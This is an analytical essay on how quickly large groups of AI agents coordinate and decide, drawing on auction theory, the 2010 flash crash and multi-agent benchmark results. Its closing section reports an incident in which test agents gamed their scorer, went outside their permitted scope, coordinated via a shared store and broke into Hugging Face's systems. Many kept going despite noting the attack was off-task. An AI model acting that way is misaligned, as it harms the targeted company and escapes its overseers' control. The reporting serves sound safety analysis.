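| 1 | Agent 1 bids 3 for A, agent 2 bids 11 for A, agent 3 bids 3 for B | Agent 2 holds A and agent 3 holds B |
| 2 | Agent 1 bids 10 for B | Agent 1 takes B from agent 3 |
| 3 | Agent 3 bids 7 for C | Every agent has a task |

Agent 2 bids 11 for A in the first round because its second choice is worth 10 minutes less. Agent 1 values B almost as much as A, so it bids only 3 for A and loses. In the second round, A is priced at 11 and B at 3, so agent 1's margins are 9, 15 and 4. It bids 3 + (15 − 9) + 1 = 10 for B.

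The three agents save 18 + 18 + 8 = 44 minutes, and none of them had to explain why a task suited it. The algorithm guarantees a total within 3 minutes of the best possible (the 1-minute step multiplied by three agents). The next-best assignment saves only 38 minutes, which is outside that margin, so the algorithm had to find the best one.

Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol (1980) is simpler. A manager announces a task, idle agents bid, and the manager gives the task to the best bidder. If the manager announces A, B and C in turn, agent 1 gets A, agent 3 gets B, and agent 2 is left with C. This saves only 38 minutes, because the manager gives A to agent 1 before learning that agent 2 is poorly suited to B and C.

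| Method | Rounds | Messages | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Net, one task at a time | 3 | 12 | 38 |
| Bertsekas's auction | 3 | 9 | 44 |
| Every agent sends its three estimates to an orchestrator | 1 | 4 | 44 |
| Discussion, with everyone writing to everyone | 3 or more | 18 or more | up to 44 |

The auction's nine messages are five bids and four announcements, each only a few tokens long. Three rounds of discussion with 300-token arguments would take at least 18 seconds, while the bids would take less than one second. But the fastest method in the table is to send the estimates to an orchestrator, which can pass them to an ordinary program that finds the best assignment.

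An operator who owns all the agents and trusts their estimates gains little from an auction, even with large groups. With a thousand agents and a thousand tasks, the orchestrator would receive a million estimates, but each agent could write its own thousand in about a minute. In an auction, agents send fewer numbers but still have to work out most of the same estimates. Auctions are more useful when agents belong to different owners or might exaggerate, though those agents also need a reason to bid honestly.

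An auction can also take many rounds. Suppose A and B are each worth 20 minutes to all three agents, and C is worth nothing. The agents keep outbidding one another until the prices of A and B reach about 20. This takes about 22 rounds with a step of 1 and about 200 with a step of 0.1. Two hundred rounds take almost no time if a program bids for the agents, but nearly seven hours if a language model thinks for 2 minutes about every bid. Starting with a large step and reducing it later makes the bidding much shorter.

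When there is only one item to sell, sealed bids can take far fewer rounds and messages than an auction that raises the price in small steps. In an example based on Nisan and Segal's formulas, a thousand bidders value an item at between 1 and 2, and the seller wants to find the highest value to within 0.001. The rising-price auction could need a thousand rounds and a million yes-or-no answers. With sealed bids, each bidder sends about ten bits once.

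### When prices never settle

Bertsekas's auction always ends, because prices only rise and every agent eventually wins a task or turns to a cheaper one. In other markets prices also fall, and price adjustment may never end. The economist Herbert Scarf published the standard example of this in 1960.

Three people each own one unit of a different good. The owner of good 1 wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, the owner of good 2 wants goods 2 and 3, and the owner of good 3 wants goods 3 and 1. Supply equals demand for every good when all three prices are equal. If they aren't, an auctioneer raises the price of any good in short supply and lowers the price of any good in surplus.

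Suppose good 1 costs 2 and the others cost 1 each. The owner of good 1 sells it for 2 and buys two-thirds of a unit each of goods 1 and 2. The owner of good 2 buys half a unit each of goods 2 and 3. Together they want 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6 units of good 2, but only one exists, so its price rises. This makes the owner of good 2 richer, which increases demand for good 3. When good 3 becomes expensive, its owner's spending pushes up the price of good 1 again. The prices circle the solution forever without getting closer to it.

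Scarf built his example to show what can happen, so it is little evidence of how often real markets behave this way. It matters for agents mainly because it shows that a faster market wouldn't help, since prices would only cycle faster. An orchestrator could calculate the right prices directly if it knew what everyone wanted, but prices were supposed to avoid the need to collect that information.

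### Decisions that prices don't make

Prices work best when different agents can do different things, but the population in the running example also has to make one joint choice. It can't choose option A for some instances and option B for others. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extends the idea of prices to many such choices. Each agent receives its own set of alternatives and confirms that the proposed option is the best in that set. This is an efficient way to check a decision, but somebody has to construct all the sets first.

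A public good, which everyone can use once it exists, raises a similar problem. Suppose an index of the documents takes one instance 60 minutes to build and then saves each of the thousand instances one minute. The group would save a net 940 minutes, but each instance would prefer that another built the index, because the builder spends 60 minutes to save itself one. Economists have designed personalised prices for public goods, under which each agent pays according to what the good is worth to it. But somebody must ask every agent for its valuation to set these prices, which is closer to a survey than a market.

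Prices also can't easily produce a plan whose parts have to fit together. If one instance designs a database and another writes the program that uses it, the value of each piece depends on details of the other. The instances need to agree on those details, and a price would be a poor way to convey them.

Companies face the same limits. *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), by the economist Ronald Coase, argues that companies exist because using a market has costs. People have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this by telling employees what to do. In Coase's account, a company grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

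AI agents could reduce the work of both bargaining in markets and managing companies, so it isn't clear which they would favour. The answer depends heavily on the size of each task. In the running example, each instance has 5.7 minutes of parallel work. Negotiating for 2 minutes over each piece would add about a third to that, while a reporting tree can hand out all the instructions in 10 minutes without bargaining. If each piece of work took a week, 2 minutes of negotiation would be trivial.

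Prices therefore save almost no time in the running example. The pieces of work are equally large and the instances start out alike, so it doesn't matter which instance does which piece, and the final decision is a joint choice. The estimate remains about 6.3 hours. Prices might save more time if the instances had to compete for something scarce, such as a test machine.

### What happens when language models trade

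In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study how language models behave as buyers and sellers. In the larger version, 100 agents each looked for a meal or a contractor for a customer, and 300 agents represented businesses. A customer's agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. It had to ask a business what it charged and whether it had extras such as outdoor seating.

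The researchers scored each purchase as

*benefit = value × fit − price*

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal normally costs $20, an agent that buys the right one for $18 earns its customer $22. An agent that buys one for $15 at a restaurant without the requested parking loses its customer $15.

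When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models still did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the extras.

Giving agents more choice reduced the total benefit. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but its results did not improve either.

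The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues report that all the models had this bias, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. They suspect it helps explain why more choice did harm, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad offer first.

A market whose buyers take the first offer reaches decisions very quickly, but the decisions may be poor. It also rewards sellers for answering sooner rather than better, so sellers have a reason to buy faster hardware and think less. Buyers could instead collect all the offers that arrive within, say, 30 seconds and then compare them. The decision would take up to 30 seconds longer, but a seller would gain nothing by answering in 2 seconds instead of 20.

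These results come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and a better model may be more patient. The experiment tests whether agents can find and compare offers, which any market of agents would depend on. It does not test Hayek's idea, because each customer's agent was buying a single order and no agent had to respond to a shortage elsewhere in the market.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomasev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect a vast economy of AI agents to emerge without anyone planning it, trading too fast for people to oversee directly. They think it will probably be "permeable", meaning closely connected to the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to people's savings and jobs. They propose designing some of these markets deliberately, for example with auctions that share out resources fairly. These proposals are not tested experimentally in the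 paper, but automated traders in financial markets already act faster than people.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces their summary.

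Most of the activity began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., unfilled offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
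| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, start selling contracts they have just bought. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stops trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. |
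| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilises and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappear for some individual shares. A few change hands for a penny, others for $100,000. |
| 2:51 | The fund's selling program finishes, while prices are rising rapidly. |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal levels. |

The fund had set its program to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) describes this loop as the core of the regulators' explanation. The fund sold its first 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when it used people as well as programs that took price into account, selling the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours.

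In Hayek's example, people respond to a price, and their responses bring supply and demand back into balance. On 6 May, the fund's program sold regardless of price, and the investors who would normally have bought at a bargain were unable or unwilling to buy quickly enough. Traders also couldn't tell from the prices why they were falling. A tin user doesn't need to know why the price of tin has changed, but the traders had to know whether the cause was faulty data, a temporary shortage of buyers or some disaster they hadn't heard about. Many stopped trading while they tried to find out, which left even fewer buyers.

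The regulators' explanation may be incomplete. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao in 2015 with fraud and market manipulation, including using programs to place deceptive E-Mini orders just before the crash. The charges affect who is to blame, but not the timing of the fall or the pause.

### The five-second pause

The Chicago exchange had set the rule for the pause in advance, as its chairman explained to Congress five days after the crash in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Many investors place stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. When few buyers are left, one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. On 6 May, a stop order for 150 contracts took the price from 1,062 points to 1,058.25, and another 150 contracts took it to 1,056. If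 stop orders would move the E-Mini by more than 6 points, the exchange's system stops matching orders for five seconds. Traders can still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause.

The price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price was more than 40 points higher.

No person could have decided to pause trading in time. The fall lasted about four and a half minutes, from 2:41 to the pause, and its steepest part took half a second. The automatic halt worked because the exchange already had a rule in place, so nobody had to notice or understand the fall as it happened.

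How much the pause helped is harder to establish. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five seconds. Duffy also credits the pause, though as the exchange's chairman he had an interest in saying so. He points out that many individual shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling for minutes after the E-Mini had turned. But he also mentions that several firms had started buying again at the bottom, so the price might have recovered without the pause.

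Other automatic halts failed or made things worse. The market-wide halt did not trigger because, at that time of day, it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by just under 10%. Many trading firms had also set their own systems to stop when prices moved too far. This protected each firm, but together the stops removed the buyers that individual shares needed. The Chicago pause stopped everyone in one market at once, so no trader had to sell into a market that others had just left.

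It took until about 3:00 for enough people to check their data and return to the market. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. They could do this because a trade is a reversible entry in a record.

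## Checking the estimate against large groups of agents

In the running example, a thousand instances would take an estimated 6.3 hours or so, compared with 100 hours for one, a speed-up of about 16. The task is invented, so this estimate can't be tested directly, but companies and researchers have run groups of three to ten thousand agents on real tasks. Amdahl's law predicts that the first few agents save most of the time. The stepping-on-toes formula predicts gains that shrink but never stop, and Gunther's law predicts that beyond a certain size, adding agents slows a group down.

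Most experiments give every group the same time or budget and compare scores. Measuring decision time instead requires setting a target score and timing how long each group takes to reach it. Suppose a team scores 60% after one hour, a lone agent scores 60% after two, and both score 70% at the end of the day. Comparing only their final scores would miss that the team reached 60% in half the time.

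### Three to five copies of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark ProgramBench are similar. Agents receive a program they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and have to write a program that does the same thing. The model's *System Card* (2026) compares one agent with a team of three on 166 such programs. All three had the same tools and saw the whole task, though one led the team. Each worked on its own copy of the code, could message the others, and had a limit of a million tokens.

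The team of three reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as the lone agent. It stayed ahead until late in the run, when both scores levelled off and converged, so the extra agents produced middling programs sooner but didn't produce better ones in the end. Under Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 1.8 with three agents implies a serial share of 33%, including overhead.

On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions, a team of five agents scored 85.4% and a lone agent 84.3%, and the team took only 20% of the time. A fivefold speed-up from five agents would mean that there was no serial work or overhead. The token limits probably explain part of the speed-up. Anthropic limited each team member to a million tokens but let the lone agent use up to 10 million, so the lone agent may have taken longer on the longest problems partly because it was allowed to keep working.

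On the easiest problems, the team saved no time, which Anthropic attributes to coordination overhead roughly cancelling the gain. On problems that earlier Claude models usually failed, the median speed-up was about 3, which implies a serial share of 17%.

The AI company Cohere got what looks like the opposite result on ProgramBench. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* (2026), a Japanese report on the tests, a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 52.1% and a team scored 61.8%. More detailed instructions narrowed the gap, with scores of 57.7% and 63.1%. The teams cost four to seven times as much as the lone agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a paper that appears to describe the same tests, reports that teams whose leader waited for its workers took 3.5 to 3.8 times as much clock time as a lone agent.

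Anthropic measured how soon each set-up reached a given score, whereas Cohere's figures cover the whole run. Cohere's single agents made about 20 tool calls and its teams at least 44, so the teams did more work before they stopped. An overseer should therefore ask whether a group is likely to stop at the first acceptable answer or keep improving it.

Cohere also varied the number of workers, which ran on a cheaper model, from 2 to 16. When the workers only investigated the original program, the score rose steadily from 59.6% to 61.8%. When they wrote or checked code, the score rose as the number of workers increased to four, then fell slightly. According to @IT, the likely reason is that each additional investigator ran the original program about seven more times and so told the leader something new, while additional programmers only received smaller fragments of the same plan.

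### Ten to a hundred agents

Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5.5 with 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Understanding AI, citing the model's system card, reports that most of the improvement came between one agent and ten. In these tests, 100 agents led after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 later caught up.

Both main formulas predict that the smaller group will catch up. By Amdahl's law with a 5% serial share, ten agents need 2.4 times as long as a hundred, so they would match the larger group's two-hour result after about five hours. With the stepping-on-toes formula and λ = 0.6, they would need about eight hours. Measuring when the smaller group catches up would therefore help show which formula fits better.

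Larger groups sometimes do worse than smaller ones, which neither formula allows for. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30%. A team of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of agents, while ten teams of ten contain only 450. The drop in scores at 100 agents resembles the downturn in Gunther's law, although that law concerns time rather than scores.

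In another Anthropic experiment, reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, and a change counted only after an agent merged it. As groups grew, they merged a smaller share of their changes, and this share fell steeply for the two oldest models. Eighty copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes but merged few of them, because changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

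Newer models merged most of their changes. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview did so mainly by having agents keep to their own files and hardly work together. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. Avoiding one another is a reasonable way for agents to reduce overhead if the task splits into independent parts, but the parts of a game have to fit together. The games were bad regardless of the model or how Anthropic organised the agents, so the share of merged changes measures how smoothly a group works, not whether it produces a good result.

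### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks, roughly, whether solutions to the equations for fluid motion always stay well behaved. One Useful Thing, a newsletter on AI, reports that the run took 88 hours and that the agents sent about 2.7 million messages. At the time of that report, nobody had formally accepted the proof, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the problem, appeared to consider the matter settled. The announcement also started a dispute over priority with researchers who had related results.

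The group that produced the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Agents could message others in their own group, but people did some of the coordinating. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems, and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to carry insights from one group to another.

The number of messages allows a rough check on the communication estimate. If 10,000 agents sent all of them, each sent about 270, or one every 20 minutes. At 36 seconds per message, as in the running example, each agent would spend 2.7 hours writing, about 3% of the run. If every agent had written separately to every other, each would have spent 100 hours writing, which is longer than the run. This fits the earlier conclusion that a very large group can work if each agent has few contacts.

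It's much harder to tell how much time the 10,000 agents saved, because OpenAI did not run a single agent or a smaller group on the problem. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said in an interview that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are so expensive.

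The formulas give very different answers for this missing experiment:

| Assumption | Time for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| Amdahl's law, 5% serial | 89.5 hours |
| Stepping on toes, λ = 0.7 | 18 days |
| Stepping on toes, λ = 0.6 | 15 days |
| Stepping on toes, λ = 0.5 | 12 days |

The other 9,000 agents saved an hour and a half under Amdahl's law, but between one and two weeks under the range of λ that Ord estimated. A run with 1,000 agents would be an unusually good test of which formula to use for large populations.

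Brown also gave most of the credit to the unreleased model, saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Understanding AI suggests he may have meant that one instance would have found the proof eventually. But that could take a long time, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours use 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one instance. Even if λ is 0.6 and the group did only as much as 251 separate agents, one instance would need two and a half years. So even if the group deserves little credit for the idea, it could account for nearly all of the reduction from years to days, which is what matters for decision time.

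### Work that a lone agent did not finish

These calculations all assume that a single instance would finish given enough time. The main evidence against this assumption is the paper Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released on 17 September 2026, in which only a team finished one of the tasks, even though the single agent had ample time. Understanding AI adds that teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way.

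One possible reason is that a lone agent has to keep everything in one context, and models tend to overlook things in very long contexts. *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, an article in The Decoder, describes tests in which researchers damaged the input text. When the damage was severe, structured teams did better than a single agent because dividing the work helped filter out noise. With clean text and equal computation, the single agent was nearly always at least as good.

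*PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could take several samples or had the same budget as the multi-agent system. The multi-agent systems scored about four percentage points lower on average. But many of these tests consist of short questions, where a single agent is unlikely to run out of space in its context window.

Results on longer projects are mixed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) had agents build whole software projects and compared teams with lone agents at equal time and at equal cost. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a lone agent had to run for 20 to 47 hours to spend as much as a team spent in 4 hours.

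| Project | At 4 hours | At equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| solar | Team ahead by 12.4 points | Lone agent ahead by 6.7 points |
| lightningcss | — | Team ahead by 1.4 points |
| delta | — | Team ahead by 10.3 points |

On solar, the team was faster, but the lone agent ended with the better program. On delta, the lone agent was still well behind after many more hours. The researchers had picked delta for the longer runs because teams had gained most on it in earlier tests, so the gap is probably larger than usual. On a fourth project, quinn, run with GPT-5.6 Sol, a team reached 96.6 points in 48 minutes, while a lone agent took 4.3 hours to reach 99.

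*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) gives an example of a team saving time. A team and a lone agent each had 20 hours to speed up software that runs a language model on two Macs. The lone agent spent $200 in that time and made the software 4.7% faster. The team spent its first $200 in about 8 hours and made the software 5.6% faster. It spent another $309 in the remaining time and reached 8.3%. For the same money, the team got a similar result about two and a half times as fast.

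So groups mostly save time, and on some long projects they also produce results that a lone agent has not reached in the time researchers allowed. An estimate that starts from a single agent taking 100 hours is unreliable for such projects, because the single agent may never finish.

### Naam's case for steep diminishing returns

In October 2026, Naam argued that a much larger group would not do far more than a smaller one. He was responding to forecasts in which millions of AI researchers working in parallel improve AI faster and faster. He objected that these forecasts are based on assumptions about what additional researchers contribute, not on measurements.

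Naam distinguishes several rates at which returns can diminish. In the milder cases, output grows as a power of the input, as in the stepping-on-toes formula. If the exponent is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At 0.2 it takes 32 times, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are worse, since each tenfold increase in agents adds a fixed amount to the output. With sub-logarithmic returns, that amount shrinks with each tenfold increase. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains on harder problems, which would be too weak to sustain runaway self-improvement.

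He also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only 60%. Fitted to a power law, these figures give an exponent of about 0.1. But experiments need chips as well as tokens, so a shortage of chips could explain the low exponent without any failure of coordination.

*Agensh* (2026) reports the largest controlled comparison that bears on Naam's claim. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to reproduce existing software. Across five tasks, the average share of tests passed was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On the task of reproducing the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

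These gains continue well past the point where the Opus 5.5 results levelled off, which is evidence against a hard ceiling at a few dozen agents. They also fit Naam's description of shrinking returns fairly well. On pandoc, each doubling up to 128 agents added about 2.4 percentage points, and each doubling from 128 to 1,024 added about 1.4. Since every group had the same six hours, the results don't show what one agent would have achieved with more time.

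There are other reasons to be cautious about extending Naam's curves. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a curve may flatten because few unsolved problems remain. Training can also change how well models work together. Brown says earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted them. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents. The results from separate teams of ten suggest that organisation can recover part of what a single large group loses.

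Naam calls the experiments imperfect and wants more data. His argument is mainly about what agents can discover, and he agrees that adding agents solves many problems faster. An overseer who accepts his whole argument should still expect a large population to reach an ordinary decision sooner than one agent would.

### Fifty agents in Minecraft

In a small trial in the video game Minecraft, researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and the company Olam Labs told 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents to build a thriving civilisation in three hours. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of the agents on the first night and that the colony never really thrived. In one example of coordination overhead, four agents took 11 minutes to choose a "sole fertilizer operator" to spread one piece of bone meal on one block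 of wheat.

The researchers described the trial in an informal blog post and mentioned no comparison with a single agent or a smaller group. The fertilizer appointment used only 44 of the 9,000 agent-minutes available, about half a per cent, so it explains little of the failure by itself. It does show that a negotiation can take far more agent time than the work it concerns.

Agents can overload a shared resource without any meetings. In one experiment Anthropic describes, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Gunther's formula treats contention as a fixed share of the work, but here the waiting agents increased it.

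### Predicted and observed behaviour

| Prediction | What groups did |
|---|---|
| With 5% serial work and no overhead, three agents are 2.7 times as fast as one, and five are 4.2 times as fast | Three copies of Opus 4.8 were 1.8 times as fast on ProgramBench, and five were about 3 times as fast on hard BrowseComp problems |
| The first few agents help most | True for Opus 5.5. In the *Agensh* tests, the first 8 agents added little and the next 24 added much more |
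| Smaller groups catch up if they have longer | Groups of 10 and 30 caught up with 100. Lone agents caught up on some software projects but not on others |
| Overhead matters most on short tasks | Five agents saved no time on the easiest BrowseComp problems |
| Very large groups do worse if everyone talks to everyone | One team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten thousand agents worked on Navier–Stokes with about 270 messages each |
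| On Navier–Stokes, 1,000 agents need 89.5 hours, or 12 to 18 days | Nobody has run this test |

The shortfall in the first row affects the running example most. If the serial share including overhead were 17 to 33%, as it was for Opus 4.8, a thousand instances would need 17 to 33 hours instead of 6.3. General Reasoning's Avalon-M1 organisations fall within the same range, at about 25%. These shares may be too high for the example, because they come from small groups on tasks much shorter than 100 hours, where planning and start-up take a larger share of the time. Even so, 6.3 hours is best treated as the time for a well-run population on work that divides well, and an operator whose task is harder to divide could easily need a day or more.

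Three faults are common enough to check for in any new result:

- The group may have had a larger budget. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. The task can differ too. In a search for software vulnerabilities, 45 cooperating Mythos Preview agents found 266 and independent agents found 21. But the cooperating agents used four times as many tokens and could search code that the others had been told to leave aside. Within the code that both searched, they found about as many per token.
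- There may be no run with one agent or a smaller group. The Navier–Stokes result and the Minecraft trial both lack one, so neither the success nor the failure shows what the number of agents contributed.
- The time may be calculated rather than measured. Anthropic's times for Opus 4.8 are derived latency, like those for Avalon-M1, so they leave out any time that agents would spend queuing for chips.

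## Timing an unplanned collective: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In nearly all the groups described so far, somebody had decided the agents should work together. In July 2026 a large group formed without anyone planning it, when AI agents OpenAI was testing acted outside their permitted scope and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents left most of their messages behind, so the incident shows, often to the minute, how quickly a large group can organise itself and how long people can take to notice.

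Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The other account, OpenAI's technical report, also covers the company's response. Both give times in UTC.

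From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and meant each one to work alone. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, while ExploitGym's creators put the impossible share at 30 to 40%. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used.

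Nobody planned for the agents in the attack to work as a group, but about 95% of them ran on the same unreleased research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### From one message to 1,200 agents

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Hours since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on what becomes the main board | 0 |
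| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | 3 |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages | 6 |
| 9 July, about 08:30 | The future main coordinator arrives | about 10 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds login details that work at Hugging Face | 35 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The same agent gets internal data out of Hugging Face's systems | 54 |
| 11 July, 08:00 to 09:00 | More agents join the attack than in any other hour | 57 to 58 |
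| 11 July, about 16:00 | Most of the board's traffic concerns the attack | 65 |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many runs end at once, including those of leading coordinators | 74.5 |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files, an average of one every six seconds. That is about 58 per agent, compared with about 270 in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, though many of the agents on the board were active for only part of the period. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack.

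OpenAI dates the first entry on the board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours earlier than Wijk and colleagues do. OpenAI's time may be that of a test entry, because Wijk and colleagues report that the agent that founded the board spent about seven hours making test entries before it used one to ask for help. A smaller board was also in use by 17:00, but agents soon preferred the main one.

### A change of course in one day

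Until 11 July, most agents on the board were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their test, and only a few were interested in Hugging Face. At 04:38 that day, one agent got data out of the company's systems. Another agent repeated the result and posted it, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work. By 06:00, participation was climbing fast. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

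No agent called a vote, and the group had no quorum. The agents committed to the new target some time between 06:00 and 16:00, 1.5 to 11.5 hours after the find.

Orders explain only part of the switch. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn how the scorer worked, while only 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour. The investigators didn't check these classifications closely, but the gap is large. Most likely, several hundred near-identical agents with the same problem read the same post and drew the same conclusion.

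OpenAI reports that the agents then took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to gaining administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

The main coordinator had the same test task as the agent that founded the board, but a much larger computing budget. The founder therefore sent it a file of notes and let it take over. The coordinator then handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

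The structure looks like a loose reporting tree. The coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other agents took the lead in the attack. Those agents divided the work into "lanes", and many newcomers picked one themselves.

Explicit coordination made up little of the traffic. Of the about 70,000 non-file entries that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about 5% were assignments, plans, holds and similar messages, while 53% shared information or ideas and 27% were questions or requests. The 5% figure understates the overhead because agents also had to read the board, and nobody has measured how much of their time that took.

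The agents also developed rules for sharing things. An agent could own a file, post HOLD to stop others from changing it, or post VETO to block a plan. In one team, only agent B had permission to change a certain file. The file vanished and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy but hesitated, since replacing the file would break the rule. D recalled that a teammate had once waited a set time in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown, received no veto and put the file back. B later returned and thanked it. The team had improvised a timeout, which Raft's servers also use when their leader stops responding.

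Another agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The timeout was too short for this veto right to be of much use, because agents can be busy for minutes at a time.

Vetoes could work when an agent asked before acting and was willing to wait for a reply. One agent asked whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A second agent objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. Few other ethical objections had any effect. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on.

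New habits spread at very different speeds:

- When an agent volunteered for a risky experiment and never reported back, others had warned everyone not to repeat it within about 10 minutes.
- On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. The first published the key needed to check its signature at 07:33, and 19 had done so by 09:51.
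- Personal mailboxes took much longer. An agent set one up on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea independently, and the first clear case of copying came some eight hours after that.

The agents needed mailboxes because the board had become too long for any agent to read in full. By the evening of 9 July, after less than a day, its full listing took up 14 megabytes. At four characters per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, or 27 times what fits in a 128,000-token context.

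### Duplicated work, conflicts and a shared mistake

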